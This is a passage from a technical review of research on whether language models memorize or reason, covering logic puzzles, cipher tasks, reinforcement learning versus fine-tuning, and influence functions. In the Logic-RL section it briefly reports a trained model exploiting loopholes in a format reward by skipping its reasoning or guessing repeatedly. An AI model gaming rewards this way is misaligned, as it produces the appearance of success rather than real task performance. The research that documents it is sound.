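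*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) uses small networks trained from scratch to show more directly how a network can store wrong answers without losing the ability to find right ones. In one task, a network learned facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew's crush is Helen", then had to name the crush of Adam's mentor. The researchers replaced 5% of the training answers with random names. The network learned nearly all the wrong answers and still answered new questions correctly.

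Du and colleagues tested whether the network stopped reasoning when it gave a memorized wrong answer. If so, the correct answer shouldn't be detectable in its activations for that question. A probe in the middle of the network recovered the correct answer more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. When the researchers erased information about the intermediate person (Drew, in this example) from the activations, the memorized wrong answers also became less likely, even though reciting a stored name doesn't require knowing who Adam's mentor is.

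This supports the view that a network can build its stored exceptions on top of a general procedure. It is evidence against a switch that bypasses reasoning, and against separate routes for memorization and reasoning that share no parts. However, the networks had only eight layers, and the wrong answers were deliberate exceptions to a rule. The correct answers that Llama3-8B memorized were not exceptions, so it may have stored them differently.

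### Predicting which puzzles a model has memorized

Xie and colleagues also looked for signs that a model solves a puzzle from memory. They labeled each training puzzle the model solved as "reasoning" if the model also solved a perturbed version and "memorization" if it did not. Then they trained a classifier on 80% of these puzzles to predict the label and tested it on the rest.

They measured the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher memorization rating to a random puzzle labeled "memorization" than to a random one labeled "reasoning". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best results for three-person puzzles with one changed claim were:

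| Model | Training | Information used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Answers only | Text | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | With steps | Text | 0.79 |
| Llama3-8B | Answers only | Text | 0.63 |
| Llama3-8B | Answers only | Activations | 0.70 |

The text features included the word counts and length of the puzzle, the generated steps and the model's response. Activations from the fine-tuned Llama3-8B were more informative than those from the original model. Xie and colleagues infer that fine-tuning probably determined which puzzles the model memorized.

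The labels are too noisy for the weak separation to rule out a clean switch between two modes. Suppose a model recalls the answers to 50 of its 100 solved puzzles and reasons about the other 50. When the puzzles are perturbed, it gets all of the first group wrong, and 15 of the second through ordinary slips. The method then labels 65 puzzles as memorized, and even a perfect detector of the switch would have an AUC of only 0.88. The observed values are well below 0.88, but the ceiling would be lower if the model made more slips.

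The classifiers may also be detecting difficulty. Length was one of the useful features, and a model is more likely to fail the altered version of a long puzzle whether or not it memorized the original. The continuum hypothesis would explain weak signals like these, but so would a switch that depends on something the classifiers couldn't detect. Testing several altered copies of each puzzle would give more reliable labels, because a model that solved the original by reasoning should solve most of them.

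### Newer models and better-known puzzles

Most models in 2024 failed at the largest puzzles. GPT-4o solved 68% of two-person puzzles but only 11% of eight-person ones. Models trained to reason soon did much better. In *Logic-RL*, a study by a different group that is mainly about reinforcement learning on these puzzles, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting each solved 83% of eight-person puzzles. The accuracy of o3-mini fell gradually from 99% on two-person puzzles, as would be expected from a model that reasons but sometimes makes mistakes. These figures date from February 2025, and several generations of stronger models have followed.

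The two groups report very different results for o1, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI. Xie and colleagues report 86% accuracy on puzzles with eight people and 67% on puzzles with 18. *Logic-RL* reports 20% with eight people. It also reports lower accuracy for o1 than for GPT-4o on three-person and four-person puzzles, which is strange for a model trained to reason. A problem with the prompt or with extracting the answers seems more likely than a real weakness, but neither paper explains the difference.

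High scores have also become harder to interpret. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) recommends the puzzles because a program can generate endless unseen cases, and argues that this lets researchers clearly separate reasoning from memorization. New puzzles do rule out stored answers, but the type of puzzle may still be familiar to a model because the generators are public. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), for example, takes its two-person puzzles from a shared library of reasoning tasks, which also varies the role names (heroes and villains, for instance). A newer model may have trained on thousands of such puzzles, so solving another would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar logic.

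Training data probably contains many copies of famous logic puzzles and their solutions. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variations that keep the structure of the reasoning but change details and solutions. Models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variations. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the models on these puzzles, so the gap also appears when models learn puzzles from ordinary training. Unlike Xie and colleagues, though, they didn't control the training, so they couldn't measure how often a model had seen each puzzle.

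## Whether reasoning training reduces dependence on common tasks

GPT-4 became much better at rare ciphers when it wrote out its steps, but it still did best on rot-13. Unlike GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 had reasoning training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues ran the first test of whether such training removes the effects of task frequency and output probability (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, October 2024). They used a preview version of o1 from September 2024.

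### Common and rare tasks in o1

The researchers reused tasks from their earlier study, leaving out those with many examples because o1 was expensive to run. On the original test sets, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they compared: shift ciphers, Pig Latin, acronyms, linear functions and sorting. It formed 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter ones correctly, compared with GPT-4's earlier scores of 76% and 3%.

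Scores this close to 100% can hide a real difference, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Suppose the odds of a correct answer on the rare version of a task are always a third of the odds on the common version. A model that gets 99.5% of the common version right would still get 98.5% of the rare version right, and a small test could easily miss that gap. On a harder task, where the model got only 70% of the common version right, it would get 44% of the rare version right.

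McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word begins with "i", so o1 had to compare at least the second letters. On these lists, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers, they varied how likely the decoded sentences were. o1 decoded rot-13 and rot-12 about equally well on the most likely sentences, but did better at rot-13 on less likely ones.

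Output probability also had a clear effect on accuracy. Cipher accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and three other tasks showed the same trend. The researchers suggest that a model may drift toward likely text as it writes its steps, or may favor a line of reasoning because the answer looks plausible. They couldn't tell which because OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought.

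Self-checking might explain why the gap between the two shifts returned only for less likely sentences. If a model decodes "bridge" as "briege", the mistake is easy to notice and the model can try again. A mistake is harder to notice in a sentence that is already close to nonsense. Self-checking would then remove the extra rot-12 errors from the score for ordinary sentences but not for unlikely ones.

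### Thinking tokens as a measure of effort

OpenAI hid its models' chains of thought but reported how many tokens each one contained. Token counts aren't capped at 100% as accuracy is, so they can show a difference in difficulty when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model decodes a common cipher correctly on 95% of attempts and a rare one on 60%. If it recognizes every failure and makes up to five attempts, it will be almost perfect on the common cipher and 99% accurate on the rare one. But it will need an average of 1.65 attempts for the rare cipher and 1.05 for the common one.

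The preview model used far more tokens for rot-12 than for rot-13, and for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though its accuracy was nearly identical within each pair. For the other three tasks, it used almost the same number of tokens on both versions. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely text.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of frequency effects because tasks also differ in ways unrelated to how common they are. A model may have to spell out a word to find its second letter, which takes more tokens however common the task is. Rot-13 also has a helpful symmetry, since the same shift both encodes and decodes. The earlier models in the comparison answered without written steps, so they provide no token counts to compare with o1's. The study therefore found a gap in token use but can't show whether reasoning training made it smaller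 or larger.

The same difference makes the accuracy results harder to interpret. Unlike those earlier models, o1 had both a chain of thought and training that rewarded correct answers, and either could have helped it with rare tasks.

### Later reasoning models on all 25 shifts

The o1 results describe a 2024 preview and aren't a reliable guide to current models. *Strategy-Induct*, from May 2026, appears to have the most recent test of reasoning models on the full range of shifts, though its newest reasoning model dates from January 2025. The researchers gave each model 25 seven-letter words at every shift, or 625 words in all.

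Their breakdown by shift shows only how much their method raised or lowered accuracy compared with a plain request to reason step by step. But the overall scores with the plain request limit how large any frequency gap could have been. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini missed 10 words. Even if all ten were at the 22 shifts other than 1, 3 and 13, it decoded 540 of the 550 words at those shifts. The last column applies this worst case to several models:

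| Model | Reasoning model | Words correct, out of 625 | Minimum accuracy on the 22 rarer shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 497 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 500 | 77% |
| o3-mini, low setting | Yes | 585 | 93% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | Yes | 609 | 97% |
| o3-mini, high setting | Yes | 615 | 98% |

Task frequency therefore had at most a very small effect on o3-mini's accuracy in this test. GPT-4o's score shows that an ordinary model can decode most words at rare shifts if it writes out its steps, so reasoning training can't explain all of the improvement since GPT-4. However, other ordinary models did much worse, including Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 44%.

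The test used only the group of most likely words from Prabhakar and colleagues' cipher experiment. With o1, there had also been no gap between shifts for the most likely answers, so these results don't show whether o3-mini would have a gap for unlikely words.

Formatting errors can also lower such scores and be mistaken for an inability to decode. When o3-mini was prompted to write down a strategy first, its accuracy at the high setting fell from 98% to 25%. The researchers attribute the drop largely to answers in the wrong format.

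Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the reasoning models released in 2026. The November 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues measured which shifts small models prefer when they answer immediately, which is a different question. A new test would need to use unlikely answers and record token counts, because current models may well decode ordinary words without error at every shift.

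### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same task

Commercial models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning training. A cleaner method is to train copies of one model differently and then test them on something their training didn't cover. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, did this with an 11-billion-weight Llama model. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.)

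One task is a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 2, a 3 and a 4, the training rule allows 10 + 2 + 3 × 4 = 24. Under the new rule that sum comes to 27, and a correct answer is 13 + 3 + 2 × 4. The other task is navigating a city. The model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly right".

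Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images. This table gives accuracy under the new rule:

| Task | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation steps, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation steps, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In every row, reinforcement learning improved performance and fine-tuning reduced it. But the gains in the card game were only three or four percentage points, and the model still failed most hands. In navigation, the drop from 81% to 1% after fine-tuning looks more like a habit of answering with compass directions, whatever the prompt requests, than a loss of spatial ability. Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples, which this test doesn't measure. The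 test does show that fine-tuning made the model much less able to follow a changed rule.

The reinforcement learning results also depended on more than the choice of training method. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning and found this necessary to stabilize its output format. During reinforcement learning, the model could revise its answers after feedback from a checking program, and allowing more revisions improved generalization.

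In a second comparison, *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on fewer than 5,000 knights and knaves logic puzzles, each with three to seven people. The model received 2 points for a fully correct answer and lost 1.5 for a wrong one, with a separate reward for the right format. Early versions of the format rule had loopholes, so the model learned to skip its reasoning or guess repeatedly.

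After reinforcement learning on puzzles of five other sizes, the Qwen model solved 67% of eight-person puzzles, up from 1%, and 99% of two-person puzzles, up from 49%. GPT-4o-mini solved only 12% of two-person puzzles after fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with written steps. The difference favors reinforcement learning, but training on five sizes instead of one could also have kept the Qwen model from fitting its procedure to a single size.

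*Logic-RL* concludes that fine-tuning relies heavily on memorization while reinforcement learning generalizes. A low memorization score (LiMem) would only weakly support this, because any model that solves nearly all puzzles, original or altered, scores low. The paper also reports that the trained model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 125% higher than the starting model's. But the problems were from 2021 to 2024, so the model may have seen some of them in pretraining, and better recall could account for part of the gain.

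Reinforcement learning doesn't always perform better. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (December 2025), Lu, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen models the full description of a system of ten yes-or-no variables that influence one another. Some questions asked how probable a variable's value was after another variable had been observed (association). Others asked what would happen if a variable were forced to take a certain value (intervention), or what would have happened if its value had been different (counterfactual). No system appeared in both training and testing.

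For models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning gave better results than fine-tuning on association and intervention questions, but worse results on counterfactual questions. For the model with 3 billion weights, it gave worse results on all three types. When the test questions were of a different type from the training questions, reinforcement learning gave better results for the two larger models.

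In the main comparison, the fine-tuned models also had to answer immediately, while the models trained with reinforcement learning could write out their steps. A 32-billion-weight model with no extra training beat its fine-tuned counterpart when prompted to reason, so much of the advantage at that size may come from writing out the calculation. The smallest model attempted step-by-step calculations before reinforcement learning but rarely succeeded, and afterward it gave answers directly. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model needs some initial competence for reinforcement learning to work.

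The choice of training examples may matter as much as the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the data used for supervised fine-tuning so that models that process images and text generalize as well as they do after reinforcement learning. If filtering works, fine-tuning doesn't inevitably produce narrow learning.

### How reinforcement learning amplifies rare solutions

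The need for initial competence has a mathematical explanation. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) assume that pretraining data contains good step-by-step solutions, but only rarely, and work out how reinforcement learning affects a model pretrained on such data.

The main task is to multiply a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. For the list −1, 1, −1, a long solution gives the running products −1, −1, 1. A short solution gives only the final answer, 1. A share p of the training examples have long solutions, and the rest have short ones. With 50 numbers there are about 10¹⁵ possible lists, so a network can't succeed by storing answers.

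Small networks quickly learned the long solutions, but they continued to produce them only about as often as the training data did. The rest of the time they wrote a short answer that was no better than a guess. Their accuracy, when the software sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, was therefore

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

or 62.5% for p = 0.25. When the software always picked the most probable token, accuracy at p = 0.25 was only about 50%, even after millions of training examples.

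The reason lies in the decision to stop. A long solution begins with the first number in the list, and a short guess matches that number half the time. Once the network has written it, the probabilities of continuing and stopping are

P(continue) = 2p/(1 + p)  and  P(stop) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

The network is more likely to continue than to stop only if p is greater than 1/3. Below that threshold, it stops after one token, even though it has already learned how to solve the problem.

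Reinforcement learning changes the proportions. In its simplest form, the network writes many answers and trains only on the correct ones. Nearly all the long answers survive this selection but only half of the short ones do, so the share of long solutions after one round is

p_new = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long solution each round. The share of long solutions rises from 5% to about 10%, 17%, 30% and 46%, crossing the threshold in the fourth round. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified network. In their experiments with p = 0.25, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after a few rounds of reinforcement learning, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50.

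The pattern also held for harder tasks. Small networks' accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers rose from nearly 0% to 100%. The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which had written solutions. It quickly caught up with a copy that had learned from written solutions to every problem, then kept improving and began to write solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that by then it was drawing on its pretraining.

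This suggests how reasoning training could make a model's performance on ciphers depend less on task frequency without teaching it anything new. A model might usually guess at rot-12 but occasionally decode it letter by letter. Rewarding correct answers would make the letter-by-letter method its usual response, and that method works at any shift. But the model must already be able to carry it out. When Tsilivis and colleagues began reinforcement learning too early in training, the answers could get longer without becoming reliably correct.

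### Why rare problems may gain less

A problem that a model never solves produces no correct answers to amplify. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, argue that this kind of training favors what a model already does well. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual form of reasoning training.)

To control frequency directly, researchers first trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, making some digits much more common than others. The frequency of the i-th most common digit was proportional to i^(−β), so at β = 1.2 the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly.

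The more uneven the original training data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits in this second stage. Training mainly on rare digits helped at first, but the network then began to forget the common ones. A network that started reinforcement learning from random weights did not lose coverage in this way.

Coverage here means the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

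1 − (1 − q)^k

A model might solve one problem in half its attempts and another in 2% of them. Its average accuracy is 26%, and with 100 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve the first and has an 87% chance of solving the second. If training raises its success rate to 95% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second, average accuracy rises to 47.5%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem in any number of attempts.

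Nguyen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they trained language models on a mixture of easy and hard reasoning problems. Performance on easy problems improved disproportionately. The hard problems did more to extend what the models could solve, but prolonged training on them made the models worse at easier ones. A problem counted as easy if the original model could already handle it. Common problems are often easy in that sense, but the researchers didn't measure how often the problems appeared in pretraining.

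This is compatible with the results of Tsilivis and colleagues. In their experiments, a rare method solved every instance of the task, so rewards could lead the model to use it throughout. If a rare problem needs knowledge or a method that the model seldom uses successfully, rewards will mostly improve its performance on other problems. Rare ciphers are a favorable case because the same method decodes both rare and common ones.

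### Traces of training in written reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also leave traces of the particular problems used in training. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems and repeatedly sampled its solutions. As training went on, its solutions to the same problem became more alike. After 200 steps, its solutions followed at most two distinct patterns of reasoning on 45% of the training problems, compared with 22% of unseen problems.

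The researchers used this to build a test for whether a problem had been in the training set. The test samples several solutions and counts the edits needed to turn each one into the most similar other solution, adjusting for length. The score is the average of the smallest counts, and it should be lower for problems seen in training. Across eight models, the test's AUC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the best competing method and 0.5 for chance.

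Four of the eight models came from other developers, and the unseen problems for these models came largely from competitions and other collections. Differences in difficulty or style might have made the solutions to those problems more varied. The models that the researchers trained themselves provide a fairer test. Their AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, with the highest for a model trained on knights and knaves puzzles.

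These traces fit the counterfactual idea of memorization, since training on a problem changes how the model responds to it later, but they don't show that the model stored the answer. Training may have reinforced one way of solving the problem until the model stopped using others, and that method could still work on new problems. Zhang and colleagues found that solutions to unseen problems also became more uniform, though to a lesser degree.

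Memorization can also affect individual words within a chain of thought. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* describes a method called STIM, which the researchers applied to OLMo 2, a model with searchable pretraining data. At each token, STIM takes the 20 most probable candidates and checks whether the model's ranking matches how often each candidate follows the preceding words in the pretraining data:

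local score = rank correlation(model's probabilities, frequencies in the data)

Two other scores use words that often occur together, based on the question and earlier parts of the answer. In one example, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that "pitanga" was "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81 because "appearing 5" is a common phrase.

The local score was the highest of the three for up to 67% of wrong tokens. One of the three has to be highest for every token, so this doesn't mean that memorization caused 67% of errors. The correlation is closer to a measure of how strongly ordinary text statistics influence each step, much like output probability in the cipher experiments. A high correlation doesn't prove memorization, because frequent continuations are often correct.

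The study also compared common and rare versions of several tasks, with and without written steps:

| Task | Common, with steps | Rare, with steps | Common, no steps | Rare, no steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a formula | 89.8% | 39.3% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| Counting items | 43.1% | 19.2% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Capitalizing titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |

The researchers conclude that written steps widen the gap between common and rare versions of a task. For formulas, the gap grew from 22 to 50.5 percentage points, but accuracy on the common version was 33% without steps, so the gap could not have been larger than 33 points. The gap narrowed as a proportion, since the rare version kept 34% of the common version's accuracy without steps and 44% with them. It still widened when measured in odds. Some of the rare versions used longer numbers or binary arithmetic, which would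 be harder even if they were common. In the capitalization task, steps lowered accuracy on the common version, where the model could apparently recall familiar book titles directly.

OLMo 2 was not tested before and after reasoning training, so these results are about written steps rather than the effect of rewards. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that familiar problems can still mislead models built to reason at length. Ten reasoning models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3, averaged 28% on 158 short problems that differ slightly from familiar ones. In one problem, a square loses a side and the model must say how many corners it then has. Models that fail say five, perhaps because that is the answer to a familiar puzzle about cutting off a corner.

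The 28% figure can't establish a frequency gap without the models' scores on the original problems. The main experiment is even less informative about training data. It raised accuracy to 85% by putting the correct answer in the prompt, and a model can copy that answer without having memorized anything.

### Accuracy, effort and mechanism

Reasoning training could reduce a model's dependence on common tasks by helping it make fewer extra errors on rare tasks, need less extra writing to solve them, or solve them by a different internal process. The evidence for fewer extra errors is good when the answers are high-probability text and the procedure is simple, as with o3-mini on ciphers. No study has shown a reduction in extra writing, which would require token counts from the same model before and after reasoning training.

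The better accuracy doesn't require a different mechanism. A model will make fewer mistakes on every shift if it uses the same noisy procedure but checks its work, or if it more often chooses a procedure it had already learned, as in the experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of a deeper change by approximating each trained network with a straight-line extension of the original:

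f_new(x) ≈ f_old(x) + (slope of f_old with respect to the weights) × (change in weights)

The approximation works well if training mainly adjusts how a network uses its existing computations, but fails if training has substantially rebuilt them. Reportedly, it often described language models well after reinforcement learning, and the models' internal representations had changed little. Observations from *Logic-RL* also suggest that training mainly adjusts existing computations. Checking and self-correction appeared within the first ten training steps, and related words such as "verify" gradually became more frequent.

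So far, the evidence favors the view that reasoning training makes models use existing abilities more, rather than giving them a new mechanism. This may depend on the length and content of the training, because Nguyen and colleagues found that training on hard problems moved the models' representations further from where they began. Neither study tested common and rare versions of the same task in a language model, so reasoning training may still change how a model handles rare ciphers in ways these broader measurements miss.

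## Tracing answers back to training documents

When a model's training text is available, researchers can count how often the parts of a question appear in it, or estimate which documents made an answer more likely. Accuracy on common and rare tasks doesn't show which training documents a model learned from.

### Common numbers in arithmetic

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) compared models' arithmetic accuracy with how often terms appeared in the Pile. They tested GPT-J-6B and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile by the research group EleutherAI. A typical question was "What is 24 times 18?", where the first number was below 100 and the second was from 1 to 50. The prompt contained up to 16 solved examples.

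The researchers averaged the accuracy for each first number and ranked these numbers by how often they occur in the Pile. They then calculated

performance gap = (accuracy for the most common 10% of numbers) − (accuracy for the least common 10%)

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 36% of the multiplication problems right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. It got 88% of the addition problems right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile.

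On one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap fell from 39 points with two solved examples to zero with eight. With eight examples, the model was 99.6% accurate, so almost no gap was possible.

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the differences. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. Comparing 24 with 23 is fairer because they are almost the same size, and accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24. But 24 has many factors that allow shortcuts (24 × 15 is the same as 12 × 30), while 23 is prime. Separating the effect of frequency from that of ease requires controlling the training text, as *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) does by inserting artificial tasks into it.

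The gap also can't show what the model learned from its training data. A common number appears in more completed calculations, such as 24 × 7 = 168, and probably in more demonstrations of how to multiply. GPT-J-6B could have memorized more answers involving common numbers or learned to apply a method to them more reliably.

### Matching phrases in questions and answers

Counting single numbers is of little use for questions in ordinary language. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted pairs of phrases instead. They took short phrases from each question and its correct answer, and kept the pairs that a separate model rated as similar in meaning. In translation, for example, "good morning" might pair with "buenos días". They then searched the training text for documents containing both. For a question phrase a and an answer phrase b, they estimated

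P(b | a) = (times a and b occur in the same document) / (times a occurs)

They compared this with the probability the language model gave b as part of the correct answer. They call the rank correlation between the two, over all pairs in a test, distributional memorization. It is 1 if the model's probabilities put the pairs in the same order as the training text does, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A model can score high without copying any passage word for word.

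The researchers applied this to the Pythia models, which range from 13 million to 12 billion weights and were also trained on the Pile:

| Task | Distributional memorization | Trend in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Above 0.35 | Increases |
| Exam questions that test knowledge | Above 0.25 | Decreases |
| Exam questions that need reasoning | Generally weaker | Decreases |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the training text |
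| School mathematics | Not significant | Less agreement with the phrase counts |

The larger models tended to do better on every task when the training text contained more matching pairs. So relevant documents seem to have helped with translation, even though the models' word choices didn't follow the phrase counts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models transferred translation skills between languages.

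The trivia result is good evidence that factual answers depend on how often the facts appear together. The missing correlation in mathematics is much weaker evidence of how a capable model solves those problems, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of them. The researchers also define distributional generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization. A model would therefore seem to generalize if it had memorized text that the phrase matching missed, or if its probabilities were erratic.

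### How an influence function works

A document can contain the right phrases without having affected the model much. The direct way to test its effect is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) wanted to score 5 million documents, which would have required 5 million training runs, so they used influence functions, which estimate the result with calculus.

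Training searches for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over N documents, where the loss L measures how badly the model predicts a document. Suppose that one document, x, now counts slightly more than before, by an amount ε. The best weights become

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ)

As ε increases from zero, these weights change at the rate

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

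The gradient ∇L(x) shows how much the loss on x responds to a small change in each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the best weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, limits weight changes that would worsen the model's predictions on other documents.

The last step converts the change in weights into a change in the answer. If f is the log-probability of the answer, then

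influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

A positive score means that giving the document more importance would make the answer more likely.

Suppose a model has only one weight, that raising this weight reduces the loss on the document at a rate of 8, and that the curvature is 4. Emphasizing the document then moves the weight up at a rate of 8/4 = 2. If the answer's log-probability rises by 0.5 for each unit of weight, the document's influence on the answer is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

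For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent. They also left out the attention components, which move information between positions in the text. To compare long answers with short ones, they divided each score by −log P(answer), the amount of information in the answer.

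### Different documents for facts and calculations

The researchers studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. They used 5 million documents from all stages of pretraining, containing about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Each got half of the factual questions right, which included the height of the tallest mountain and the year that Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

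Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Each model could already do its tasks with at least 80% accuracy. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores covered these steps as well as the final answer.

Ruis and colleagues then looked for answers among the 500 most influential documents for each question. A larger language model helped with the search, and the researchers checked its finds by hand. For slope questions, they also looked for explanations of the method among the top 100:

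| Material among the most influential documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual question | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| Answer to a mathematical question | 7.4% of questions | 0% |
| Formula or code for calculating a slope | 16 of 20 questions | 20 of 20 questions |

The 7.4% apparently represents two questions, which would be 5% of 40. For both questions, the answers to the individual steps were in separate documents.

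The slope of a line is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), so a line through (1, 2) and (3, 10) has a slope of 8/2 = 4. One document that influenced the model's answers to slope questions was a computer program that calculates the slope as a step in finding the equation of a line from any two points. The program could help the model with every slope question, even though it didn't contain the answers.

If the models learned a general method, the same documents should matter for different questions that use it. The researchers tested this by correlating the influence scores of pairs of questions across all 5 million documents. Questions on the same mathematical task had clearly correlated scores in three of the four combinations of model and task. The correlation was strongest for questions about slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation.

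Questions about slopes are also worded similarly. To check whether the similar wording explained the result, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked similar but required no calculation, and these mostly showed no correlation. Some of the shared influence did seem to come from how the steps were formatted.

Individual documents also tended to influence mathematical answers less than factual ones, and the total influence varied less from question to question. This is consistent with a model learning a method from many documents that each contribute a little. But in the larger model, influence on mathematical answers was slightly more concentrated in the highest-ranked documents, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers suspect noise, since the top-ranked document for one question was unrelated to it.

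Code was heavily overrepresented among the most influential documents for mathematics. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often as their share of the sample would predict. The pattern was similar among documents that made the correct text less likely, so code seems to affect mathematical answers strongly in both directions.

### Remembering a method

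These results support the possibility that a model can depend on its training data for a method rather than for the answer, which differs from both retrieving the answer and reasoning independently of the data. For example, a model that has learned the slope formula can calculate the slope of the line through any two points, rather than only recalling that the line through (1, 2) and (3, 10) has a slope of 4. Its knowledge of the formula may still come from particular documents.

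The usual tests for memorization would miss this dependence, because the formula still works on altered problems and no single document is essential for learning it. But removing every document that explains the method might leave the model unable to calculate slopes.

A model may do worse on rare tasks because it has seen too few demonstrations of the method, so lower accuracy on them isn't proof that it retrieves stored answers. Stored methods can also be narrow. For example, a letter table for rot-13 may explain GPT-4's results on ciphers when it doesn't write out its steps.

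Influence scores relate training documents to the probability of an answer. That relationship could arise whether facts and methods share one mechanism or use two, so the scores can't establish whether they use different parts of a network.

### What the sample may have missed

Ruis and colleagues searched 2.5 billion tokens, which are only part of the models' pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. The researchers consider this unlikely for such simple calculations. They also searched part of the sample for answers in documents ranked outside the top 500, and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

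This check is convincing for arithmetic but much less so for the other tasks. It found a complete answer to only one arithmetic question, and just three answers to steps from the slope and equation questions. The sample contained hardly any answers to slope questions, which may partly explain why the top documents contained none. The evidence that the model learned a method for slope questions comes more from the formulas and from the influence that different questions shared.

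The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Slopes and simple equations are standard school topics, so the training data probably contains many explanations of them. The study didn't test rare methods, for which a model might have learned only a few answers or a narrow shortcut.

Ruis and colleagues also left out fine-tuning data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning data and reports that difficult math and code examples influence mathematical reasoning the most. This agrees with the pretraining result on the importance of code.

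### Checking influence scores by retraining

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which is rarely true of a language model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well the scores work in practice in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models on text with and without the sentences that support certain facts, then selected the facts that only the models trained with those sentences knew. If influence functions work as intended, the supporting sentences should rank highly for those facts.

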